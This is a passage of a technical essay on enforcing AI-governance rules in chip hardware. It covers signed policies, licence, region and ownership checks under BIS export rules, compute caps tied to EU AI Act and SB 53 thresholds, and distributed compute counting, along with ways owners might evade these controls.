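The authority can then sign the hash *q* of any policy. A program first completes the checks that produce *q*, then presents the signature. The TPM verifies the signature and replaces *q* with *p*. The authority can later allow another policy for the key by signing that policy's hash, without changing what the chip stores.

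The old policy also remains valid, because its signature never expires. To prevent its reuse, the authority can include a check such as "version counter ≤ 7" in each policy and raise the counter to 8 when it issues a replacement. But this requires sending a message to every chip, and an owner who prefers the old policy might block it. An expiry date in each policy would limit how long the old one stays usable, though an owner could still extend that time by cutting the power.

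Approvers need the text of every branch so that they can recalculate *p* before they sign. If they see the first branch in full but only *b*, the 32-byte hash of the second, they cannot tell whether the second requires an administrator's signature or only a check that always succeeds.

Firmware updates for small devices can use a similar list of commands. The IETF's working group on software updates for the Internet of Things designed a signed file called the SUIT manifest, which mixes conditions with directives. Conditions can check such things as whether the device is the right model or a file has the expected hash, and directives can tell the device to download, copy or start a file. The device carries out the commands in order and normally stops if a condition fails. It can try several alternatives in turn, or repeat a command for each listed component, but the manifest format has no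 general loop.

The comparison with a TPM policy is limited because SUIT directives change the device. A SUIT manifest would therefore work better for delivering a new policy file than for expressing the rules inside it. Its sequence number would help with delivery, because a device can reject a manifest older than the one it already has. Its format would also help, because it is encoded in CBOR and described in CDDL, and EverCDDL generates formally verified parsers for formats of this kind.

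### Policies compiled into circuits

A policy evaluator can be built in hardware. In *Policy-Driven Memory Protection for Reconfigurable Hardware*, Huffmire, Prasad and colleagues (2006) turned policies into circuits for an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can change after manufacture. Modules on such a chip often share memory, with nothing to stop one from reading another's data. The policy defines a language, which is the set of legal sequences of memory accesses. Each symbol in the language is a triple of a module, an operation such as reading or writing, and a range of addresses.

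In one example, module 1 prepares some data and hands it over to module 2. The policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a regular language:

*A*\* (nothing | *T* *B*\*)

The asterisk means "any number of times". Only accesses of type *A* are legal until module 1 accesses the shared range, which is the trigger *T*. After that, only module 2's accesses, *B*, are legal. A compiler converts the expression into a finite automaton, reduces it to the fewest possible states and writes it out as a circuit. Any access without a matching transition leads to a rejecting state, so the design fails closed.

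Huffmire and colleagues found that a policy to keep modules apart used about four logic cells for each address range, on an FPGA with 10,570 cells. Each of their example policies had few ranges and took fewer than 50 cells. They estimate a delay of at most two clock cycles, or 10 nanoseconds on an FPGA that runs at 200 megahertz. Finding the right range took longer as the number of ranges grew, but engineers could split this search into stages so that new accesses need not wait.

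Some policies need many more states. A Chinese wall policy prevents anyone who has seen one client's files from seeing a competitor's. With two pairs of competitors there are four permitted combinations, and with 20 pairs there are more than a million. Huffmire and colleagues report that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of groups of competitors. A designer could avoid this by running a separate small automaton for each pair and allowing an access only if all of them accept it. For 20 pairs, this would take 20 automata with a few states each instead of one with more than a million.

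The DAGGER language can express more than finite automata over memory accesses can. In *DAGGER*, Cunningham, Chenji and colleagues treat a hardware monitor as a stream that takes in data, such as processor instructions, and produces an output for each item. A policy author can write a stream that runs until some condition holds and then hands control to another, so a monitor might, for example, become stricter after a program reads secret data. Cunningham and colleagues defined the language in the proof assistant Coq, so that policy authors can prove their policies correct, and wrote a compiler to Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits.

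They tested four policies on an open-source processor. One redirected writes away from a protected region of memory. Another kept a separate list of up to 32 return addresses and raised an exception if a function tried to return elsewhere. Together the four policies added about 1 percent to the processor's area and power consumption. Five benchmark programs took exactly as many clock cycles as before.

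These results apply more to small monitors in general than to DAGGER's compiler. The processor's code was too complex for Cunningham and colleagues to insert the generated Verilog directly, so they used it as a starting point and implemented the policies themselves. A Coq proof would therefore not automatically cover the circuits they measured. They also wrote the memory addresses into the circuits. A monitor could switch between stages its author had planned but could not accept a new policy.

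A monitor that can load new rules may need much more hardware. *Micro-Policies*, by Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues, describes a processor that attaches a tag to every piece of data and checks each instruction against software-defined rules for the tags. A hardware cache stores recent results, and trusted software computes the rest. In simulations of an earlier version, programs typically ran less than 10 percent slower, but chip area increased by 110 percent. This processor checks every instruction and every word of memory, so flexibility does not fully explain the difference from DAGGER's 1 percent. A guarantee processor that checks a rule once at the start of a training run would have far less to do.

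An approver could also update a circuit on an FPGA by signing a new configuration file and sending it to the chip. But such a file can describe almost any circuit that fits, including one that leaks data or ignores the policy, so approvers would have to examine a general-purpose design again, even if its author had started from a regular expression. It is safer to keep the circuit that runs automata unchanged and send only a table of states and transitions. A recognizer can check that every entry names a valid state, and approvers can use the standard algorithm to test whether the old and new tables accept the same sequences.

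## Licence, ownership and amendment rules written out

Many of the rules governments might put on an AI chip are short enough to write out in full. The four here are a licence for one named chip, a restriction to approved regions, a ban on firms that listed firms own, and a procedure for amending a limit. The guarantee processor should evaluate the licence, region and ownership rules separately and run a workload only if all three allow it. If they were permit rules in one Cedar policy, satisfying any one would be enough for the workload to run.

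### A licence for one chip

A licence needs only comparisons with constants, so a fixed list of checks is enough. An authority could sign this one for chip 12:

```
device_id == "chip12"
clock < 2027-04-01T00:00Z
policy_version >= 8
```

The chip runs if the signature is valid and all the checks succeed. Each licence is itself a small policy, and the authority renews it by signing a new one with a later date.

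The version check follows a suggestion by Petrie and Aarne that each licence state the oldest version of the rules the device may use. An owner who refuses to install stricter rules can't use the next licence. The owner can still ignore the new rules until the current licence runs out, so shorter licences bring changes into force sooner but make more work for operators. Licences can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link to a data centre with no internet connection.

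The rule relies on the device's identity, its clock, its version number and the authority's signature. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key could use its identity on other hardware, and someone who steals the authority's signing key could license anything. The owner is best placed to tamper with the clock or restore an old copy of the memory that holds the version number. Petrie and Aarne consider counting processor cycles instead of time, but warn that an operator could then save up usage by leaving a chip idle.

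Before releasing a licence, the authority should ask whether any request could succeed after the expiry date. Clearly none could if the licence has three checks joined by "and". The answer is less obvious if somebody adds an alternative, such as permission to run whenever a maintenance engineer signs the request, because that alternative needs its own clock check.

### Approved regions

US export controls already have regional limits. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Department of Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*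 (2026). It applies when someone ships or transfers a chip, whereas a rule on the chip would need the chip's current location.

A location check based on communication delay gives an area rather than a point. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Lyon within two milliseconds could be up to 200 kilometres away. That area includes Geneva and a strip of Italy. The evaluator should therefore receive the set of all countries the chip could be in, which here is France, Switzerland and Italy. Cedar can test such a set:

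```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when {
  context.now < context.locationExpires &&
  !context.countries.isEmpty() &&
  [Country::"France", Country::"Germany", Country::"Italy"]
    .containsAll(context.countries)
};
```

This policy refuses the chip in Lyon because it might be in Switzerland. If the answer came within half a millisecond, the area would shrink to 50 kilometres, all of it in France, and the policy would allow the chip.

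Using Cedar's hierarchy for regions would give the wrong answer here. A chip that could be in either France or Switzerland would have both as parents and pass the test `resource in Country::"France"`, so uncertainty about its location would help the owner. The set version needs its `isEmpty` test because `containsAll`, like Rego's `every`, is true for an empty collection.

Before release, approvers should therefore check whether the policy ever allows a request with no countries in it. They can do this with a test policy, as in the overflow example.

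An owner can delay the chip's answers, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. To make a chip abroad appear to be in France, the owner would have to copy its secret key to a machine near Lyon or get the server's operator to sign a false report. If the measuring software runs on the customer's machines, as Nvidia's does, the customer might also be able to alter its results. Trusted code then has to work out which countries the area covers, so whoever supplies its map decides which country disputed territory belongs to.

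### Ownership through intermediaries

The BIS rule on regions exempts companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, if they meet certain reporting requirements. A chip that applied this exemption would need facts about ownership as well as location. Ownership is harder to handle, and the best example of the difficulty is BIS's "affiliates rule" of September 2025.

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and other organizations that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them. The affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025) extends these restrictions to any foreign firm owned "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed firms. If the rule covers a firm because of its owners, that firm's stakes in other firms count too. Board seats and other forms of control do not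 count (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*).

The rule is not in force in December 2026, though its wording has not changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension "through" 10 January 2027 in one sentence and "until" that date in another. This leaves it unclear whether the suspension covers 10 January, and a chip's clock check would need an exact moment. National Law Review expects the rule to start on 10 January, while Dechert expects it to return once the extended suspension expires, unless BIS acts (*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026).

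Suppose listed firm A owns 60% of B, B owns 30% of D, and listed firm C owns 25% of D. The rule covers B because A owns more than half of it. B's stake in D therefore counts in full, and D is 55% owned:

30% + 25% = 55%

Multiplying the stakes along the chain instead would give A 18% of D through B (60% of 30%). Adding C's 25% would bring the total to 43%, and the rule would not cover D. BIS's example rules out this method. In it, two listed firms own 35% and 15% of a company that owns half of another company, and the rule covers both companies, although multiplication would give the listed firms only 25% of the second.

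To find that D is 55% owned, the evaluator has to combine recursion with a sum. Recursion alone would reach B but not D, since no single firm owns half of D. A sum over listed firms alone would stop at C's 25%, since B is not on the list. Datalog with a sum can express the rule:

```
counts(X) if listed(X)
counts(Y) if sum(S, X: counts(X) and owns(X, Y, S)) >= 50
banned(Y) if counts(Y) and foreign(Y) and not excluded(Y)
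allow(Y) if owners_known(Y) and not banned(Y)
```

The sum adds the stake S of every owner X that already counts. The exclusions are firms that BIS has exempted by name. As with a revocation list, the condition `owners_known` requires signed evidence that the ownership record is complete. Similarly, the affiliates rule generally requires an exporter to apply for a licence if they know that a customer has a listed owner but can't find out the percentage.

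The evaluator works out who counts in four rounds:

| Round | Total for B | Total for D | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | `counts(A)`, `counts(C)` |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | `counts(B)` |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | `counts(D)` |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | None |

Cedar has no recursion and can't add up the stakes of a set of owners. Plain Datalog has recursion but no built-in addition. An author could put the owners in order and supply a table of sums, with facts such as `plus(25, 30, 55)`, much as the rules for counting signatures used a table of successors. But the table would need 5,151 facts for whole percentages and about 50 million for hundredths of a percent.

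### Adding a sum to Datalog

Recursion through a total can go wrong, as with a rule that allows a chip only if fewer than 100 chips are allowed. The ownership rule is safe because stakes are never negative and the rule tests for a minimum. As more firms are counted, the totals can only rise, so the evaluator never has to withdraw a conclusion. This makes the sum a monotone aggregate. Ross and Sagiv (1992) showed in *Monotonic aggregation in deductive databases* that recursive rules with aggregates have a least solution if they are monotone in this sense and the values they combine are suitably ordered.

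Database researchers have long used a similar problem, called company control, as a test case. One firm controls another if it and the firms it already controls together own more than half of the other firm. In an example from *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a person owns 80% of one company and 30% of another, and the first company owns 31% of the second. The person therefore controls 61% of the second company.

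A designer who copied the company-control rule onto a chip would let D through. Under that rule, each controller's stake is counted separately, so A has 30% of D, C has 25%, and neither controls it. The affiliates rule adds together the stakes of all listed firms. It also applies at exactly 50%, whereas company control requires more than 50%.

*The Vadalog System* (2018) describes the monotone sum as an extension that some Datalog-based systems support, not a standard feature. The designers of a policy language would therefore have to define it precisely. Suppose two listed firms each own 25% of a company. A system that collects the stakes as a set of numbers would store 25 only once and get a total of 25% instead of 50%. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020) avoids this by collecting each stake with its owner's name, as the policy above does.

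### Signing the answer as a fact

The other remedy is to do the calculation off the chip. A ministry could apply the ownership rule to company registers and sign a clearance, valid for perhaps a month, for each firm that passes. The policy on the chip would only need to check that the customer has a current clearance, which takes one condition in Cedar or a few fixed checks. A signed ban would not work, because the customer could withhold it.

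Having a ministry sign clearances saves the chip from storing and updating ownership records, but it moves the 50% threshold out of the policy. If the ministry started multiplying stakes along ownership chains, or lowered the threshold to 25%, approvers who compared the old and new policies would see no difference. The ministry could also refuse a clearance to any firm it disliked. In a system for rival states, that would give one signer much of the power that voting was meant to divide. The states could require several signatures on each clearance, with each signer running the same published program, but they would first have to agree on the ownership data.

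As a compromise, the chip could check the answer without calculating it. Suppose C owned only 15% of D. D's clearance could come with the signed ownership data and the set of firms that count, which are A, B and C. The chip would check that the set includes every listed firm in the data, and that the firms in the set together own less than half of each firm outside it. Here they own 45% of D.

If both checks succeed, D cannot be covered, because the recursive rule starts with listed firms, all of which are on the list, and never reaches a total high enough to add a firm from outside it. The chip needs only one pass through the data, so a language with bounded loops and addition is enough. The signers vouch for the data, and the threshold stays in the policy, where approvers can see it. This seems better than a bare clearance when one customer's ownership data are small enough to send to the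 chip.

### False ownership records and shell companies

None of these methods helps if the ownership records are false. The records come from company registers, the firms themselves and the data centres that serve them. A listed firm could hide its stake by having someone else hold the shares on its behalf. BIS cites opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate data in some countries as problems.

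Data centres also have a commercial reason not to check their customers too closely. The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts foreign data centres that give large amounts of computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how such data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

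An owner can also avoid the threshold honestly. If C sold six of its 25 percentage points in D to an unlisted firm, D would be 49% owned and the policy would allow it. BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further investigation, and it can add a firm to the Entity List by name. BIS has to make that judgement itself, but the policy can apply the result as soon as the new list reaches the chip.

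Before releasing the ownership rule, approvers should check whether a banned firm could become allowed if one of its owners moved its shares into a new, wholly owned company. BIS adopted the affiliates rule partly to stop listed firms from avoiding the restrictions by creating new companies. The policy above passes this test because the new company holds the same stake and counts whenever its owner does.

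Since the affiliates rule covers only foreign firms, an author might mistakenly put `foreign(Y)` in the recursive rule instead of the one for `banned`. B could then move its 30% of D into an American subsidiary, which would not count, and D's total would fall to 25%, even though the words "directly or indirectly" suggest that D should remain covered. No algorithm can determine whether such a loophole exists for every recursive policy, but a solver could search all ownership networks of up to six firms and would find this one, which needs only five.

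### Changing a limit within a range

Suppose the sample policy file, with its limit of 1,000,000 units, has seven keys, and any four approvers may move the limit between 500,000 and 2,000,000. All other changes still need five. CEL, the expression language that Kubernetes uses, suits this rule because it can filter and count a list:

```
new.version == old.version + 1 &&
new.keys == old.keys &&
new.limit >= 500000 && new.limit <= 2000000 &&
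old.keys.filter(k, k in signed_by).size() >= 4
```

Here `old` is the policy on the device, `new` is the proposed one, and `signed_by` lists the keys whose signatures trusted code has verified. The last line goes through the device's own keys, which are all different, so it counts each approver once. If it went through `signed_by` instead, a file that repeated one valid signature four times could pass.

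Testing that the keys stay the same is just as important. Petrie and Aarne would let updates change who can approve later updates. Without this test, four approvers could replace the other three and then make any change they liked.

The rule relies on verified signatures and on the device's copy of the old policy. Anyone who steals four keys can change the limit. An owner who can restore an earlier copy of the device's memory can reinstall old amendments, because the version numbers would match. An owner could avoid a lower limit by never installing it, but the licence rule's version check would stop the chip at the next renewal.

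Approvers should ask whether any series of amendments could take the limit outside its range. Fixed bounds prevent this, because every amendment has to respect them. But if the rule instead let four approvers raise the limit by up to 10% at a time, eight amendments could more than double it.

Five approvers can still change the bounds by replacing the amendment rule. The designers could make the bounds permanent, but then the bounds would have to be right the first time, like any layer that nobody can update.

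### The same rules in the other languages

Most of these rules can also be written in the other languages, sometimes at greater length or with more help from trusted code.

| Rule | Fixed list of checks | Cedar | Datalog | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Shown above | One permit rule, after trusted code verifies the signature | Comparisons of dates, with the clock as a fact | One condition, after trusted code verifies the signature |
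| Regions | An alternative for each approved country, and a location report that names only one country | Shown above | Negation, to test that no possible country is unapproved, and evidence that the set of countries is complete | A test of every country, and a test that the list is not empty |
| Ownership | A signed clearance | A signed clearance | Shown above, with a monotone sum | A signed clearance, or a function that adds up a list so that the chip can check the answer |
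| Amendment | All 35 groups of four signers, and trusted code to compare the old and new files | Seven terms, each worth 1 if an approver signed and 0 otherwise | Rules that count signatures, and comparisons for the range | Shown above |

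## Compute caps and other rules that need memory

A policy evaluator can check a licence using only the licence itself and the clock. A cap on training compute also depends on history, because the same request for another 10²⁴ operations may be allowed in the first week of a training run and forbidden in the tenth. Trusted code has to keep a running total of operations, often across thousands of chips, and make sure the owner can't lose part of it.

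### Thresholds in current law

Laws already use such totals. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as a possible systemic risk. Its provider must assess risks, test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that the figure covers the entire training process, and cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

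Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The July 2026 amendments postponed rules for high-risk systems but left these duties in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

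The Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher one (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

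California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Comparable laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that bills in Congress have yet to pass.

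The EU and California impose duties above their compute thresholds but do not forbid crossing them. A chip could turn either threshold into a cap by stopping there unless it had a licence. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the chip would need only a new number. If lawmakers also decided to count the computation used to produce synthetic training data, the counting code might have to change too.

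### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and halt it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor sees only one execution, up to the present, so it can't base its decision on what the program might do later or might have done instead.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. Let Γ be the set of executions that a rule permits, σ an execution, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ,

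σ ∉ Γ ⟹ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

In other words, every violation happens at some definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

A compute cap fits this definition. Let *c*ⱼ be the number of operations in step *j* and *L* the cap. The rule permits an execution if, for every *i*,

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ᵢ ≤ *L*

If an execution breaks the rule, its total first exceeds *L* at some step. Every continuation from that step has the same beginning, so it breaks the rule too. The monitor needs to store only the total so far, *u*, and it allows a step of *c* operations if *u* + *c* ≤ *L*. Basin et al. (2012) likewise classify access rules that depend on past actions as safety properties.

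A rule that every operator must eventually get a turn on a shared cluster is not a safety property, because however long an operator has waited, the turn could still come. A ban on leaking secrets through a program's behaviour is not one either. Telling whether an output reveals a secret requires knowing what the program would have produced with a different secret, and a single execution doesn't show that.

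A guarantee processor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Suppose an operator must file a report within 30 days of passing 10²⁵ operations. A missed deadline is a definite violation, but the processor can't prevent it, because it can't write the report or stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The approvers could instead forbid further operations after the 30 days unless the report has arrived, which the processor can enforce by halting the accelerator.

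The monitor also needs enough memory. Schneider's monitors may have infinitely many states, though he expects real security policies to need only modest storage. An exact count up to 10²⁶ fits in 87 bits, although it has too many possible values to list each one as a state of an automaton.

Halting before a violation requires knowing the size of the next step. If a guarantee processor received the operation count only once a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could overshoot the cap by up to 10²⁰ operations. That is a millionth of a 10²⁶-operation cap, so approvers could allow for it by setting the limit slightly lower.

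### Limits over a time window

Some rules concern recent history instead of the whole past. Temporal logic adds operators such as "once" and "since" to ordinary logic, and metric temporal logic attaches time limits to them. For example, once[0, 30) `inspected` is true if an inspection took place less than 30 days ago.

Without time limits, these operators need very little memory. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that a monitor needs only the state from the previous step. To check that nobody has revoked a licence since its issue, a device can update one bit *s* at each step:

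*s*(now) = issued or (not revoked and *s*(before))

A device enforcing a rule with time limits may have to remember several dates. Suppose a rule requires that an inspection took place between 7 and 31 days ago, so that the laboratory has had a week to report problems. If inspections took place ten days ago and yesterday, the older one satisfies the rule today. The device must also remember yesterday's, because that one can satisfy the rule once the older one is more than 31 days old.

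A cap over a time window needs a sum as well. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums, maximums and other totals to a metric temporal logic. Their main example forbids a credit card user from withdrawing more than $10,000 in 31 days. A similar rule for compute might be:

always, for every operator *u*: SUM(*a*) over once[0, 31) `used(u, a)` ≤ 10²⁴

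Here `used(u, a)` records that operator *u* performed *a* operations. The device has to know when each operation took place so that it can subtract that operation 31 days later. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) points out that a window can contain any number of events, so in general no fixed amount of memory is guaranteed to be enough. If an accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs for the chip) a second, as Petrie and Aarne assume, 31 days produce almost 27 million entries.

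There are two ways to limit the memory a monitor needs. One is to assume a maximum number of events per unit of time, as *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) does. The other, from Faymonville and colleagues, is to produce results at fixed intervals and store one summary per interval. With hourly intervals, a 31-day window needs 744 totals plus one for the current hour, or about 9 kilobytes at 12 bytes each. The device would count some operations for up to an hour too long but would never drop one early.

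A limit per calendar month would need only one total, which the device resets on the first of each month. But an operator could then use one month's allowance on its last day and the next month's on the following day, which the sliding window prevents.

A sum can count identical events only once, as it could with equal stakes in the ownership rule. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws $9 and $3, then another $3 three days later, and their logic gives a total of $12 instead of $15. It would also count two training steps of equal size as one, so each record needs a unique number.

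### Counting across many chips

Large training runs use many chips, which constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B does 1,000 more and sends its result back, with a note that 3,000 operations went into it. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it counts those 2,000 twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each session, which lasts from one restart of a chip to the next. Their algorithm has four steps:

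1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The accelerator's guarantee processor creates a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the processor attaches its entire log, which lists every session it has heard of and the count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.

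The total for a piece of data is the sum of the counts in the log. In the example, the logs develop like this:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A already has its own count of 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets 3,000. Keeping the higher count is right because a session's count never falls, so the higher count is more recent and includes everything in the lower one.

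Each chip has a count of the work that could have influenced its own data, but not an up-to-date total for the whole cluster. That count is the figure needed to enforce a cap on one model. The processor therefore has to check the cap when data arrive as well as when the accelerator computes. With a cap of 3,000 operations, two chips could each do 2,000 separately, but neither could then accept the other's result. An owner can't get around the cap by withholding the log, because the log travels with the data.

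Each log entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for the session ID and 12 for the count, plus one bit that marks whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which they consider small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. But a short message of one megabyte would need a log 30 times its size. Processors could reduce this overhead by sending only the entries that have changed.

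Petrie and Aarne also suggest that intermediate nodes could combine the counts of a group of chips. This would save space, but if a chip's count arrived both in a group total and under its own session ID, the receiver would count that work twice.

If a chip sends a message while still computing it, the log goes out first, and later operations could affect the end of the message. The processor can add an allowance to its count in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance. This makes each count slightly too high, but the excess does not build up from message to message because the receiver keeps the maximum for each session.

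The algorithm measures possible influence, which can differ from a law's definition of training compute. If a chip runs a model for customers in the morning and joins a training run in the afternoon without a restart, the morning's operations count too. If a developer generates a thousand chains of reasoning on separate chips and trains on only the best ten, the log may omit the operations that produced the other 990. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap.

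### The cap as a policy

The decision takes three rules in Datalog with a maximum and a sum:

```
latest(S, N) if source(S) and N = max(M: entry(S, M))
used(T) if T = sum(N, S: latest(S, N))
allow if used(T) and requested(R) and T + R <= 10^26
```

The entries come from the device's own log and any log that has just arrived. The first rule finds the highest count for each session, the second adds those counts, and the third checks the total against the cap. R is zero for incoming data that need no further computation. The rules are not recursive, so the maximum and the sum avoid the problems that recursive aggregates can cause.

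The order in which logs arrive makes no difference. If *L*(*s*) is the count for session *s* in log *L*, or zero if the log has no such session, merging two logs means taking

max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*))

for every session. The maximum has three useful properties:

max(*a*, *b*) = max(*b*, *a*)

max(*a*, max(*b*, *c*)) = max(max(*a*, *b*), *c*)

max(*a*, *a*) = *a*

The first two properties mean that a device can merge logs in any order or grouping. The third means that receiving the same log twice changes nothing. Suppose three logs arrive, one with A at 2,000, one with A at 2,000 and B at 1,000, and one with A at 2,500. Merging them in any order gives 2,500 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,500. Adding the three logs' totals would give 7,500. Addition has the first two properties but not the third, so a single running total overcounts when results travel back and forth. Some distributed databases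 use the same method, called a grow-only counter, to combine counts from several servers.

The sample policy file measures compute in units of 10²⁰ operations, but the device should add up exact counts and convert only the total to units. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 28 hours to complete one unit. If every processor rounded its count down to whole units before sending it, a million sessions could each use almost 10²⁰ operations and the log would still show zero, although together they had used nearly 10²⁶, the entire cap.

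The exact counts are too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers, so trusted code would have to merge the logs, add them up and give Cedar the total as a fact. The policy would then be a single comparison. Approvers could still see the limit in the policy, but comparing policies would not reveal a change in how the device counts, because that change would be in the firmware.

### Results that return as outside data

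A developer could export a half-trained model, restart the chips and reload the model as if it were ordinary training data. The new log would start from zero. The guarantee processor therefore has to treat any data loaded from outside as possibly containing the results of earlier computation.

If a model leaves with a signed copy of its log, the processor can check the signature and restore the counts when the model returns. For data that arrive without a log, Petrie and Aarne offer two options, both starting with a hash of the data. An auditor can inspect the data, perhaps by sampling, and certify that people produced them. Or someone can prove that the data are old, for instance by showing that the hash appeared on a public blockchain months earlier. The processor could also accept small amounts of data without explanation, provided it logs them so that they can't add up unnoticed.

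An allowance for small amounts of data would stop a developer from smuggling in a whole model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would take 2,000 days to bring in at a gigabyte a day. But the size of data is a poor guide to the computation used to produce it. About six gigabytes of text can hold a billion words written by a larger model, and a smaller model can learn a good deal from them.

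The delay does not stop a developer from passing a cap, but it makes doing so slow. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting takes 27 months. If each run takes *r* months, the total is

9 × 3 + 10*r* = 27 + 10*r*

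The total reaches 30 months only if each run takes at least nine days. A million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent utilization, would finish a run in about three days, for a total of 28 months. With 100,000 chips, each run would take 29 days and the total would be over three years. Even with this small correction, the delay would be a serious obstacle to building one model in ten consecutive stages.

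It would do much less to stop a developer who trained ten separate models. The models wouldn't depend on one another, so the developer could train them without gaps, wait three months after the last one, and then train a final model on their outputs. With a million chips, the first ten runs and the wait would take about four months. The final model would probably be weaker than one from a continuous run of 10²⁷ operations, but more than 10²⁷ operations would have contributed to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of seconds might be enough to hinder unauthorized parallel work. That seems plausible for chips that exchange updates constantly, but not for models that share results once.

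Longer delays also burden honest developers, who would have to wait three months to train on today's news unless an auditor approved it.

### Turning back the counter

An owner might try to restore an earlier, lower count by cutting the power or replacing the contents of the device's memory. Whether this helps the owner depends on what the device counts.

With the distributed algorithm, restarting the accelerator resets the count to zero but also erases its data. Reloading last week's model with last week's signed log is also harmless, because that model contains none of the work done since. The signature must cover both the log and a hash of the model. Otherwise, the owner could attach an old log to new weights.

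Session IDs must never repeat. Suppose a chip restarts after counting 2,000 operations, and a faulty random number generator gives it the same ID as before. Other processors would keep the old maximum, so they would not count the first 2,000 operations of the new session. If two chips shared an ID, the processors would record only the higher of their counts. Petrie and Aarne require the guarantee processor to have a secure random number generator.

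A cap on one chip's lifetime use, or on its use in the past 31 days, is more vulnerable. The total isn't tied to a model, so the device has to preserve it through every restart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends monotonic counters, which can go up but not down, for any such total. One version burns a fuse on the chip for each increment, which is hard to reverse. According to the paper, this is practical only for small numbers that rise slowly, such as the number of licence activations.

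The method might extend to compute if each fuse counted a larger unit. With one fuse for every 10²⁰ operations, a chip running constantly at 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 1,600 fuses in five years. But if the device burned each fuse after completing a unit, an owner could cut the power every 27 hours and never burn one. The device should burn the fuse first and then allow the operations, so that the owner loses the rest of the unit if the power is cut.

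Fuses cannot store a detailed log or subtract old operations from a total as they fall outside a time window. A device could keep those records in ordinary memory, sign each new version with a secret key, and number it with a small monotonic counter. After a restart, it would accept only the version whose number matched the counter. If none matched, it would have to fail closed, since an owner could otherwise reset the total by deleting the records.

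### Estimates from chips, speed and hours

A developer can also estimate training compute without monitoring any messages, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they put to use, and the time. For 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 percent utilization and 30 days, this gives

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

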